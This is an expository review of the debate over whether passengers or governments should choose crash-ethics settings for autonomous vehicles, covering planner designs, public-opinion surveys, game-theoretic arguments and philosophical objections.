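The weights can change how a vehicle overtakes a cyclist. Suppose one way of overtaking gives the passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 5, in some small unit, and another gives each of them a risk of 4. The average risks are 3 and 4, so a planner that considered only the average would choose the first way. The differences between the two people's risks are 4 and 0. If the planner gives average risk and inequality equal weight, the totals are 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 0 = 4, so it chooses the second way. It does so whenever inequality has more than a quarter of the weight of average risk. This choice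 quadruples the passenger's risk to reduce the cyclist's by a fifth, which many passengers would find a strange idea of fairness.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which considered only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They gave equal weight to the principles they tested. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. The simulated accidents give weaker support, since the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car, though there were few accidents to compare. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the discount for responsibility.

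None of the four parts favours the passenger as such, so a user who controlled these weights would choose between ideas of fairness and could not make the car plainly egoistic. Geisslinger and colleagues call user choice an important requirement and allow that individuals may want different weights, but they also want the values to come from a social consensus among all road users.

### Finding out what the user wants

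Few people could say whether they want a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, so several proposals record their wishes in other ways. Shaw and Schneble (2021), in *Advance Car-Crash Planning*, borrow from advance care planning, in which patients discuss and record how they want doctors to treat them if they later become unable to decide. Shaw and Schneble want the person and the car to share the decision, because a person cannot process a crash fast enough to decide and a computer has no ethical capacity of its own. The person would supply ethical preferences beforehand, and the car would apply them to the data it has at the time of the crash.

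This fits Millar's comparison with medicine well, since people would think the choice through beforehand. But Lin's truck case still poses a difficulty, because people could not foresee every situation their instructions would cover.

In *From Human Negotiation to Agent Negotiation*, Jansen (2026) proposes giving every road user a software agent to represent them. A passenger's agent would model how much room the passenger likes to leave, how hard they are willing to brake and how readily they give way. It would start from a short questionnaire or a calibration drive, then learn from the manoeuvres the passenger accepts or overrides. A pedestrian's agent might ask approaching cars for larger gaps. The agents would negotiate with each other under shared safety rules and tell their users the outcome, for example that the car gave way early to keep its preferred safety margin.

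Jansen's proposal improves on the knob by also representing the person in the road. But as with the child's transponder, negotiation cannot satisfy both sides in the tunnel, so whoever writes the shared safety rules makes the decision the knob would have given to Steve. Jansen also notes that many people will have no agent, so cars will have to infer their intentions from how they move. The proposal, a position paper about future traffic, mostly concerns merging, crossing and giving way, where compromise is usually possible.

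### What a car can detect and predict

All these designs need good estimates of what would happen on each path. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a car on a two-lane bridge with an oncoming bus drifting into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash only if the bus swings back in time. The car has to estimate how likely and how severe each result is, and how reliable its sensors are, before it can apply any ethical weights.

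Errors in these estimates can easily cancel the user's choice. In the knob's published example, turning the dial from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the switching point from 0.5 to 0.75. If the car overestimates the pedestrian's risk by 0.25, it will behave as it would in impartial mode with a correct estimate. The user would then have less control than a finely graded dial suggests.

Predicting injuries is also hard. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) models a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. The model uses the estimated crumpling of the car's front for the barrier and the speed of impact for the pedestrians, then converts both to a common scale so that the car can compare them. In one run, a car travelling at 20 metres per second began braking 10 metres before the obstacle and still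 hit it at 17.3 metres per second.

Pickering and Burnham had to make some strong assumptions to keep their crash model simple enough to run in real time. The road is straight, the steering angle stays constant, and the model leaves out detailed friction. They also treat the pedestrian's age as fixed, although they list it among the main influences on whether a pedestrian survives, so a car using this model would calculate the same chance of survival for a frail 85-year-old and a healthy 25-year-old in the same crash.

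Current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or gender, and they cannot always count the people in front of them, according to *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a technical critique of the debate by a doctoral researcher who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz. Children are harder to detect because they are small. A setting to save the larger group may fail when one pedestrian hides another from view.

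Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default rather than swerve. Swerving creates new dangers that the car cannot predict well, especially if it leaves the road, where it may lose grip, roll over or hit something it had not detected. He points to United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that still need a human ready to take over. The regulation allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the new path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard.

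Under these conditions, a knob would have almost no effect in the standard dilemmas, because the car would brake in its lane whichever mode Steve chose. In altruistic mode, it still could not swerve into the wall, since that would be less safe for him than braking. In egoistic mode, it could not swerve into a passer-by to save him.

This argument has two weaknesses. Goodall notes that combining braking with swerving is often more effective at motorway speeds, so a strict braking rule could lead to more deaths once cars can better predict the results of a swerve. More importantly, the rule covers only emergencies, so the car would still need a set distance to keep from a cyclist.

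### Driving systems without an explicit weight

The knob and the Munich planner both need software with an explicit score to adjust. An end-to-end driving system has no such score while it is driving. It learns from examples to turn camera images and other sensor data directly into a path or into steering and speed commands. How it balances a passenger against a cyclist depends on a huge number of parameters, none of which is the weight on the passenger's life. *StyleDrive* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for personalised end-to-end driving, described personalisation in these systems as largely unexplored.

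Researchers have since found several ways to steer learned driving systems. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one a slide bar for aggressiveness. They showed the network pairs of driving examples and labelled the more aggressive one in each pair using a simple points rule. An example scores points for speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, for closeness and for moving away from the lane line. The network learns a single style value that rises with aggressiveness, and the user can change it during the drive.

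The slide bar comes closest to a working ethics setting, but it actually adjusts speed, throttle and distance from other vehicles together. Driving closer to other vehicles shifts some risk onto their occupants, so the bar has ethical consequences, but a user who wants to arrive sooner must also accept smaller gaps. Liu and colleagues say that their method could learn several separate values if it had more data and labels. In principle, one of these could be the room a car leaves for cyclists.

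Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, trained a system to follow spoken wishes such as "I'm in a rush". They recorded thirty people driving through twenty simulated scenarios so that the system could also imitate each person's long-term habits. During training, the system's reward is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. A language model helps to choose the weights, and the minimum safe time before a possible collision, to suit the instruction and the scene. An instruction to hurry raises the weight on efficiency. The trade-off between speed and safety is therefore explicit during training, but passengers see only the instruction. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Personalized Autonomous Driving*, keep such preferences adjustable while the car is driving.

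Imitating a driver's habits is also different from carrying out their ethical choice. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) presents a dataset and a training method for matching individual driving styles. A car that copied its owner perfectly would also copy a habit of passing cyclists too closely, even if the owner would be ashamed of it on reflection. Millar's standard of informed consent requires an explicit decision, so years of careless driving would not meet it.

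Developers could instead train a system on people's ethical judgments, but they may not get what they intended. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a system that learned from human ratings of its behaviour in simulated driving scenarios. Its utilitarian version was supposed to minimise casualties, but the raters rewarded self-sacrifice, and the system learned to prefer that. A user who selected "utilitarian" on such a car would get the raters' preference for self-sacrifice instead.

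Combining the two kinds of software could restore a place for the user's weights. A learned system would propose several paths, and a separate planner like the one from Munich would score them. This seems feasible, since Geisslinger and colleagues say their planner can work with various methods of generating paths. However, the user's setting could only affect the choice among the proposed paths. If the learned system never proposed waiting behind the cyclist, no setting would make the car wait.

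## What do people say they want?

Researchers have asked the public who should choose ethics settings and which setting people would want in their own car. Far more studies cover the second question.

### Who should decide?

In June 2014 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on robot ethics, asked readers of Robohub both questions, a couple of weeks after the site published Millar's article on the tunnel case. About 113 people replied, 93 of them men. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 44% thought the passenger should decide how the car responds, 33% favoured lawmakers, and 12% favoured manufacturers or designers. This fits the modest version of Millar's position, that Steve has a better claim to decide than the manufacturer, though the passenger's lead over lawmakers was much smaller.

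Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) sorts the reasons people gave. Of the reasons for letting the passenger decide, 55% were about the freedom to make life-and-death decisions, and 10% were about owning the car. Only 12% were about the passenger being the person most affected, which is close to Millar's reason. People who preferred lawmakers mostly wanted an impartial decision, a democratic one, or a common rule so that all cars would behave consistently.

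In the tunnel case, 64% of respondents said the car should drive on and kill the child, and 36% said it should swerve and kill them, its passenger. About half of each group found the question easy. The most common reason for driving on, at 32%, was that the child was at fault for being in the road. Another 20% thought a car should always put its passengers first. One of them wrote: "I bought the car. It should protect me."

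This is weak evidence about the general public. The respondents were mostly men who read a robotics site and chose to answer, and many had probably just read Millar. They also had to imagine being the passenger. Parents who had instead imagined their own child in the road might have answered both questions differently.

### Approving of one car and buying another

The best-known evidence on what people would choose comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys run between June and November 2015. *Science* published the work the following year. The 1,928 participants were US residents who were paid 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

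In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. A further 451 people considered crashes involving between one and a hundred pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people the car could save.

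People were less willing to buy a self-sacrificing car than to approve of one. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even those who pictured a relative rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But they gave a median likelihood of 19 out of 100 for buying a car that would sacrifice them both, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several types of software. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

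Respondents did not want the law to close this gap. When 376 people rated how far they agreed with legally enforcing such sacrifices, average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario. It was highest for software that saved ten lives, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 46 out of 100. Finally, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car with and without a law requiring it to minimise deaths. The median rating was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

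### Why this is a problem for both policies

These results suggest that if users choose the setting, many will put passengers first, including people who think cars that do this are worse for everyone. This may create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each buyer's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* cites the surveys as a reason not to let individuals program their own cars, and predicts that people would also favour their relatives and people who resemble them.

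The difference between what people approve of and what they would buy also makes it unclear what a personal setting would reflect. Millar wants the car to act on Steve's wishes, but Steve may believe that cars should minimise deaths and still want one that saves him. The car would serve his interests if it followed his choice as a buyer, but it might kill him against his will if it followed his moral judgment.

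A mandatory setting has a different drawback. If it puts buyers off, more people will keep driving themselves, and human drivers may be far more dangerous than the software. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in some country. Suppose also that if everyone switched to self-driving cars, there would be 100 deaths a year with cars that put passengers first and 90 with cars that minimise deaths.

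- Half of drivers switch to cars that put passengers first: 500 + 50 = 550 deaths
- A mandate to minimise deaths cuts the share who switch to 40%: 600 + 36 = 636 deaths

On these invented figures, the mandate would cause more deaths than it prevented if it deterred more than about one buyer in ninety, because the setting matters only in rare crashes, while replacing a human driver reduces the risk on every trip. This is a strong argument against an unpopular mandate in the early years, but it depends on people still being allowed to drive themselves. Once nearly all cars are autonomous, a mandate can no longer lead many buyers to go back to driving.

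### Offering people a setting

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan which car they would buy: one that saves the most people, one that saves its occupants, one that saves pedestrians, or one that chooses at random. In the UK, 46% chose to save the most people, 23% occupants and 23% pedestrians. In Japan, 57% chose pedestrians, 25% the most people and 16% occupants. Most of these respondents did not choose the selfish setting, which Bracanović and others expect users to choose.

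But their choices were easy to shift. When respondents imagined a young relative who would often ride in the car, 57% of the British and 40% of the Japanese chose to save occupants. When the relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% of the British and 74% of the Japanese chose to save pedestrians. This second shift is odd, because your car's setting protects a relative on foot only if that car is about to hit them. Respondents may have been thinking about how they wanted cars in general to behave.

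Takaguchi and colleagues also measured how a mandate would affect people's willingness to buy a driverless car. Before they mentioned crash settings, 74% of the British and 82% of the Japanese respondents said they were likely to buy one. That fell to 47% of the British if all cars had to save their occupants, and to 60% of the Japanese if all cars had to save pedestrians. Yet about 77% in the UK and 79% in Japan were likely to buy under at least one of the three possible mandates. The researchers conclude that letting people choose would lead to the most sales.

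That is plausible but does not quite follow, because each of these answers was about a world in which every car had the same setting. Someone might buy a car that saves pedestrians if all other cars did too, but refuse to be the only one taking the risk. The survey also told people to ignore any worries about liability, which may matter a lot to real buyers. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, by Kim, Cho and colleagues, reports an experiment in which consumers choosing between vehicles cared more about measurable safety and accountable institutions than about ethical principles.

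### Choosing in secret and in public

People might choose a less selfish setting if others could see their choice. Kopecky, Jirout Košová and colleagues (2022), in *How virtue signalling makes us better*, tested this in 2017 with 2,769 volunteers, most of them Czech. The volunteers could choose a car that protects its passengers over any number of bystanders, one that minimises deaths, or one that never changes direction if doing so would kill someone. The table gives the percentage who chose each car.

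| Decision | Passengers first | Fewest deaths | No lethal swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own car, in secret | 45.2 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| Own car, visible to others | 30.0 | 58.1 | 11.8 |
| Own child's car, in secret | 66.6 | 27.9 | 5.6 |
| Secret vote on the only legal type | 20.6 | 66.9 | 12.5 |
| Public vote on the only legal type | 17.1 | 69.9 | 13.0 |

About a quarter of the volunteers would secretly choose a car that puts passengers first but would not vote to make it the only legal type. Two-thirds would vote for the car that minimises deaths. This need not conflict with the American opposition to a mandate, because the Czech question was about which type to mandate, not whether to have a mandate at all.

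Making the choice visible reduced selfish choices by a third, presumably because people expected others to disapprove. Kopecky and colleagues point out that earlier research gives some reason to expect the opposite, since people tend to distrust someone who would sacrifice one person to save several. In that research, though, the person deciding was not at risk, and a driver who accepts danger to spare strangers is likely to make a better impression.

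A government could therefore let users choose but require cars to display the setting. This would leave the decision with Steve while giving him a reason to consider the people outside the car. The rule would need enforcement, because some owners would display one setting and use another. The effect of making the choice public may also be smaller in real life, since the volunteers saw all five questions on one page and could easily notice the contrast between secret and public choices.

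Choosing in advance may make people less selfish. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes five experiments on situations where selfish behaviour benefits the individual in the short term. People who programmed a vehicle beforehand cooperated more than people who dealt with each other directly, because immediate rewards mattered less to them. Planning ahead made people more considerate in these experiments, whereas Lin worries that a calm choice made at home is morally worse than a panicked swerve. However, the experiments did not put anyone's life at stake. People also adjusted their programs to how others had treated them, so cooperation could fade if many users were selfish.

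### How the question changes the answer

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik argue in *Autonomous Vehicles* that people approve of one car and buy another because surveys make them imagine being only the passenger. They gave 300 people an imaginary £50,000 to divide between a car that swerves, killing its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and a car that stays on course. People who imagined themselves as the passenger gave about £10,000 more to the car that stays on course. When the scenario said they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians, people gave about £30,000 more to the car that swerves. They found a similar reversal with another 300 people.

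The conflict could still be real despite this large effect. Buyers are normally inside their own car when its setting matters, and when they are on foot they depend on the settings of other people's cars. Someone who might be any of the eleven people has good reason to want every car to swerve, but could still prefer to own the one car that doesn't. The wider scenario probably measured which rule people want all cars to follow.

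Answers also depend on who is to blame. In *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues report a 2021 survey of 516 Australians about six crashes. They explained the legal position in each case and added the option of letting the car choose at random. Random choice was the most popular answer in every case except one, in which the car could avoid killing anyone by seriously injuring a helmeted motorcyclist.

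One of the six crashes forced a choice between the life of a passenger and that of a bystander. A little over half of the respondents chose random selection. Of the 233 who did not, 66.5% wanted the car to drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. This is almost the reverse of the Robohub result, although both cases trade one life for one, probably because the Australian bystander had done nothing wrong, while many Robohub readers blamed the child. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes another study, by Frank and colleagues, in which most people would sacrifice the passenger to save a pedestrian even when they took the passenger's point of view.

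Fault could outweigh the number of deaths. Among Australians who did not choose at random, 58% would rather the car kill one or more people crossing illegally than one cyclist. When the car had to kill either three passengers or one pedestrian crossing legally, they split almost evenly. The ethical knob cannot take fault into account, but the planner designed by Geisslinger and colleagues does, by giving less weight to people who helped create the danger.

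The popularity of random choice is hard to interpret. In the British and Japanese survey, fewer than one person in ten wanted to buy a car that chose at random. The Australians were judging single crashes, where a lottery between two innocent people can seem fair, and the researchers' name for random choice, "Objective Decision System", may have made it sound more attractive. Some may have wanted to avoid deciding, in which case a personal setting would give them a responsibility they don't want.

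The people most likely to buy self-driving cars may also differ from the rest of the public. In the innocent bystander case, 26% of Australians who already owned a car with driver assistance wanted to save the passenger, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Experts seem less inclined to save the passenger. In *All things equal*, a 2025 study of people who work on autonomous vehicles, only a few favoured self-preservation.

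### Crowd-sourcing a rule

The largest attempt to find out which rule people want is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) explains that each visitor judges 13 crashes in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. The groups differ in features such as size, age, sex, fitness and whether they are crossing legally. In 2018, Awad and colleagues published results from almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people.

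Awad and colleagues measured how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared in players' decisions, averaging over the other features. The chance rose by 58 percentage points for humans rather than pets, 51 for the larger group, 49 for the young rather than the old, and only 10 for pedestrians rather than passengers. Players everywhere shared some broad tendencies, but the strength of these tendencies differed across three clusters of countries. The researchers concluded that policymakers should at least know about these differences.

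Some of the preferences may come from the design of the game, which has no option for treating people equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added one in a survey of 843 Americans. Only 39% wanted to save the young over the old, while 61% wanted the car to treat them equally. Support for saving more lives remained much stronger, at 82%. Awad and colleagues replied that players could correct their results with sliders, and that the main preferences had remained. Paulo and colleagues suspect that players didn't want to contradict their earlier answers. They add that "equally" could mean either ignoring personal features or choosing at random.

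The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project. He compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer, and thinks quick answers to a game are no substitute for a public morality that developed over centuries. He also accuses the researchers of ignoring the law. In an English case from 1884, a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to save themselves and a companion.

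Paulo and colleagues answer that democracies can change their laws, and that public preferences may properly influence those changes, within limits set by basic rights. Majorities can be wrong, but philosophers' moral intuitions have not proved more reliable than other people's. Paulo and colleagues also think the sailors are a poor comparison, because the sailors made one desperate decision, whereas a government that regulates cars makes a general rule in advance.

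That last point also counts against the Moral Machine. Abby Everett Jaques, in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019), objects that the game asks about individual crashes, whereas programming cars means adopting a policy. In a single crash, a player may reasonably spare the person who crossed legally. But if every car followed that rule, people who cross against the lights would face a greater risk of death on every road, and few players would have had that in mind.

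### From preferences to policy

Surveys cannot show how people will behave when they spend their own money. Respondents risk nothing by calling themselves altruistic or by refusing a car that nobody is selling. Some researchers use virtual reality to make the choice feel more real, although participants are still in no danger. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, argues that this method could give engineers more reliable data.

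How certain the outcomes are may matter more. People who refuse a car that will definitely kill them might accept one that adds a one-in-a-million risk of death. Takaguchi and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study of 40 people in Germany in which participants made more altruistic choices when their own chance of survival was higher. If that holds generally, surveys about certain death exaggerate how selfish people would be when choosing how much room their car gives a cyclist.

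Most of the samples came from online panels or volunteers, and the Czech volunteers were mainly women, many of them students or graduates. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable as estimates for a whole country. This matters less for comparisons within a survey, such as between the car the Americans approved of and the one they would buy, or between the car the Czechs would choose for themselves and the one they would vote for.

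Even a perfect survey would not establish which setting is right. Bracanović compares the question to abortion and capital punishment, where a referendum can settle the law but not the ethics. Preferences are more directly relevant to policy. A regulator needs to know what buyers want, however selfish, to predict whether a mandate will put them off. A parliament deciding who should choose the setting also has reason to consider what people want, because they will have to live with the arrangement.

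Many people would vote for one kind of car but buy another, so a parliament that wanted to follow public opinion would have to decide which preference to follow. The vote seems the better guide to a common rule, because voters decide for everyone on the road, while a buyer decides mainly for the people inside one car.

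## Should every vehicle follow one rule instead?

Gogoll and Müller think the government should choose one setting for everyone. They argue that if users choose for themselves, selfish settings will spread until everybody faces a greater risk of death, including the people who chose selfishly. They conclude that everyone would want a mandatory setting that minimises harm once they had thought through what happens when people choose separately.

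### Why selfish settings might spread

Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises a model by Gogoll and Müller in which two people travel in one car and one person in another, and the people in one of the cars will die. If both cars follow a common rule of minimising deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both are selfish, whichever car controls the outcome saves its own occupants. When each car is equally likely to have that control, an average of 1.5 people die. Nobody knows in advance which seat they will be in, so each person's risk of dying is one in three under the common rule and one in two under selfish settings.

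The incentive is easier to see with pedestrians. Suppose a car with one passenger must either hit and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger, and you are equally likely to be any of the six people. The table gives your chance of dying in such a dilemma.

| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 1/6 | 1 |
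| Your car protects you | 0 | 5/6 |

When a car must kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians, and every car minimises deaths, you die only if you are the passenger. If every car protects its passenger, you die if you are any of the five pedestrians. If only your car protects its passenger, you survive whether you are riding in it or on foot, because the other cars minimise deaths. If only your car minimises deaths, you die in either position, because the other cars protect their own passengers.

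In each dilemma, a selfish car saves one person and kills five. Making your car selfish subtracts 1/6 from your risk whatever the other cars do, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. But everyone else has the same reason to be selfish, and if they all act on it, everyone's risk rises from 1/6 to 5/6.

Some people would choose an unselfish setting on principle. As Bracanović explains the argument, they would eventually realise that selfish users were taking advantage of them and switch to a selfish setting too. To prevent this, Gogoll and Müller propose that the state impose an industry standard directly on manufacturers. They doubt that manufacturers would agree on one voluntarily, because car companies are spread around the world and their customers want something else.

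This argument is compatible with the view that the decision belongs to the user. Thoma points out that users have good reason to hand the decision to a regulator when each person's outcome depends on everyone's choices. Fishermen may support a quota for similar reasons, even though each would like to catch more. Steve could accept a limit on his own car because the same limit applies to everyone else's.

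### What the argument assumes

Users may be less selfish than the argument assumes. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked people which manoeuvres an autonomous vehicle should make in various traffic situations. Participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the conflict between private and public interest may be milder when people face risks rather than certain death.

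Still, even a minority of cars that put their passengers first could raise the average risk substantially. In the six-person example, the risk would be 17% with no such cars and 47% if they made up 45% of all cars, which is about the share of Czech volunteers who secretly chose one.

It is less clear that selfishness would keep spreading. In the example, switching to the selfish setting gains you the same 1/6 whether or not the other cars are selfish, so their selfishness adds no self-interested reason to switch. You might still switch because you resent being exploited. But you could not see other users' settings and would probably never face a dilemma yourself, so you would have to rely on the news or crash statistics to learn what others had chosen.

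The assumption of equal chances is more doubtful. Suppose someone goes everywhere by car and would be the passenger in nine out of ten of these dilemmas. Their risk of dying in one would be 9/10 if all cars minimised deaths, but only 1/10 if all cars protected their passengers. A mandate to minimise deaths is in a person's interest only if they would be the passenger less than half the time. This is probably true of most, but not all, of the people involved, since the example has five pedestrians for each passenger.

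Equal chances are more plausible in Gogoll and Müller's model, where all three people are in cars. They leave open whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians or only people in motor vehicles. If it does include pedestrians, they could defend equal chances as a condition of fairness, because they reach their rule through a thought experiment about what people would agree to. A frequent driver would then have to reason as if they might be anyone on the road. That is a respectable moral argument, but it no longer shows that the rule is in the driver's interest.

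The argument also applies only to dilemmas in which a selfish car does more harm than it prevents. In the tunnel case, one person dies either way, so someone equally likely to be Steve or the child has a 1/2 chance of dying whether all cars swerve or all drive on. A selfish setting is still the dominant choice, but nobody is worse off if everyone picks it. Gogoll and Müller's argument therefore gives no reason to take the decision away from Steve in the case Millar used to defend user choice.

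This exception depends on both deaths being certain. With Contissa and colleagues' knob set to a ratio of 99, a car would kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death. Someone equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian would have a 50% chance of dying if all cars did this, and a 1% chance if all cars swerved. A common rule can therefore help everyone even with one person on each side, provided the risks are unequal.

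### Rare dilemmas and insurance prices

A mandate would save few lives if dilemmas hardly ever happened. An engineer quoted in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) said that the car should almost always brake hard, and that only an extreme situation would call for anything else. If so, the dilemma involving five pedestrians is a poor basis for a law.

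But the same incentive arises in ordinary driving. Suppose that, over ten million overtakings, the narrow gap kills ten extra cyclists but saves two passengers from fatal collisions with oncoming traffic. People who ride in cars and cycle equally often would all be safer if every car left a wide gap. But each of them would be safer still if theirs were the only car that left a narrow one. Gogoll and Müller's argument is stronger here than in the crashes they wrote about, because cars overtake cyclists every day.

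Insurance might discourage selfish settings without a mandate. A selfish setting increases the danger to other people, so Contissa and colleagues think insurers should charge more for it or offer less cover. If everyone paid the same premium, careful users would subsidise selfish ones.

If dilemmas are rare, a small surcharge would be enough to discourage selfish settings. Suppose a selfish setting cuts its owner's yearly risk of death by one in ten million and causes five extra deaths a year among other people for every ten million cars. If we value preventing a death at £2 million, the owner gains safety worth 20p a year and imposes a cost of £1 on others. A yearly surcharge of £1 would make the setting a bad deal for any owner who weighed the figures. In simulations by Contissa and colleagues, cars likewise became altruistic when selfishness was expensive.

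Real users might not weigh the figures like this. A parent choosing between "protect my family" and a saving of £1 would probably pay the £1 without thinking about it. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that people overestimate risks that are easy to picture, and a car sacrificing its passenger is easy to picture. The government could add a tax large enough to change people's minds, but the tax would then far exceed the harm they cause, and only richer users could comfortably afford to put themselves first.

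Insurers also set prices by what they expect to pay out. If a court would award nothing to the family of a pedestrian who stepped into the road without looking, an insurer has little reason to charge more for a setting that puts such pedestrians in greater danger. Reducing the owner's cover could make things worse, since a victim's family might have to claim from an owner who cannot pay. Insurance prices therefore seem a useful addition to a legal limit on selfish settings, but a poor replacement for one.

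### Cars that react to one another

In *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) argue that studying one car at a time leaves out how cars affect each other and the transport system around them. In their first example, one car is trying to leave a crowded highway as another is trying to join it. The two are exactly side by side, with traffic close in front and behind. The car leaving has a human driver who may or may not take over, while the car joining mostly drives itself.

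Two egoistic cars might both refuse to give way, while two altruistic cars might both keep giving way, so that neither gets where it is going. Requiring both cars to have the same ethics setting would not solve this problem, because they need a rule about who goes first. Such a rule is easier to maintain than a rule against selfishness, because you gain nothing by trying to go first when the other car is already doing so, just as you gain nothing by driving on the wrong side of the road.

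Somebody still has to write the priority rule, and Borenstein and colleagues ask who would enforce it and whether it would apply to human drivers. They consider three ways to coordinate traffic, each with problems:

- Shared safety standards could fix the distance a car keeps from the one ahead at each speed. But cars differ in weight and braking, and competing companies are unlikely to agree on standards early on.
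- Cars could send each other messages, which would also give hackers a way in.
- A central computer could direct cars through each junction. The city would need a backup for when the computer failed, and a way of getting pedestrians and cyclists across.

Central control could take some ethical choices away from both users and manufacturers. Borenstein and colleagues cite a concern that such systems might give cars priority over pedestrians. If a city's computer sets how long pedestrians must wait so that cars can keep moving, it trades one group's interests against the other's, and Steve's personal setting has no effect on the result.

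People also adapt to the rules that cars follow. In a second example, Borenstein and colleagues describe two self-driving cars at a busy junction with pedestrians and other road users, and ask whether people would exploit the cars' caution, for instance by weaving between them. A mandate to minimise deaths would also give people a reason to travel together, because self-driving cars would be less likely to steer into a car with two people in it than a car with one. Gogoll and Müller would welcome more car sharing for environmental reasons, and think it highly unlikely that people would pay strangers to ride with them.

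Thoma adds two cases where coordination might help everyone. Self-driving cars could prevent traffic jams by sharing a common driving style. Requiring fuel-efficient driving could cut emissions, which she thinks may matter more than selfish crash settings. A driver who hurries gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but shares the pollution with everyone.

These examples make a good case for common rules on giving way, following distances and emissions. They give less support to a single weighting of passengers' lives against other people's, since cars could follow the same priority rules and still weigh lives differently in a crash. Looking at the whole transport system may also raise doubts about private cars. Borenstein and colleagues note that Japan's high-speed trains had run since 1964 without a reported accidental death, and suggest that better railways might be a more practical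 way to improve transport.

### The case against any ethics setting

Bracanović thinks cars should have no ethics setting. He tests personal and mandatory settings against utilitarianism and duty-based ethics, mainly Kant's, and thinks both kinds of setting fail both tests.

Bracanović expects people to choose personal settings from selfish motives, so the settings would fail Kant's test. A setting that reflected its owner's dislike of some race or age group would be just as bad. Personal settings also fail the utilitarian test because they favour the passenger over everyone else and, as Gogoll and Müller argue, lead to more deaths.

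Bracanović also thinks that both kinds of setting use people merely as means, which Kant forbids. A customer uses a delivery driver to get a pizza, but the driver has agreed to this and gets paid. Nobody can presume that the driver would also agree to be run over by the customer's car so that it can avoid hitting a truck. Bracanović sees the same wrong when the state chooses the victim to save a larger number. He says that even a human ethics committee that could freeze time to debate each crash would be using people if it did not ask them.

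This objection applies to the delivery driver, whose body is used as a brake. It applies less well to the tunnel, because the child's death does nothing to help Steve, who would survive just as well on an empty road. Many philosophers think it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In a case by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair that Hölzer discusses, an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small autonomous car, with one person inside, into its path. If the cars were connected, a rule that only minimised deaths would require this. Bracanović's objection is therefore a good reason to forbid a mandatory setting from using people in this way, but it doesn't show that every mandatory setting is wrong.

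Bracanović's other duty-based objection to a mandatory ethics setting is loss of autonomy, because the state would take over life-and-death decisions that people should make for themselves. A German government commission shares this objection and also opposed offsetting lives against each other. But Bracanović's own proposal, a ban on ethics settings, would take the decision away too. A passenger who would rather die than kill a child could not set the car to act on that preference. If loss of autonomy counts against a mandatory setting, it counts equally against a ban.

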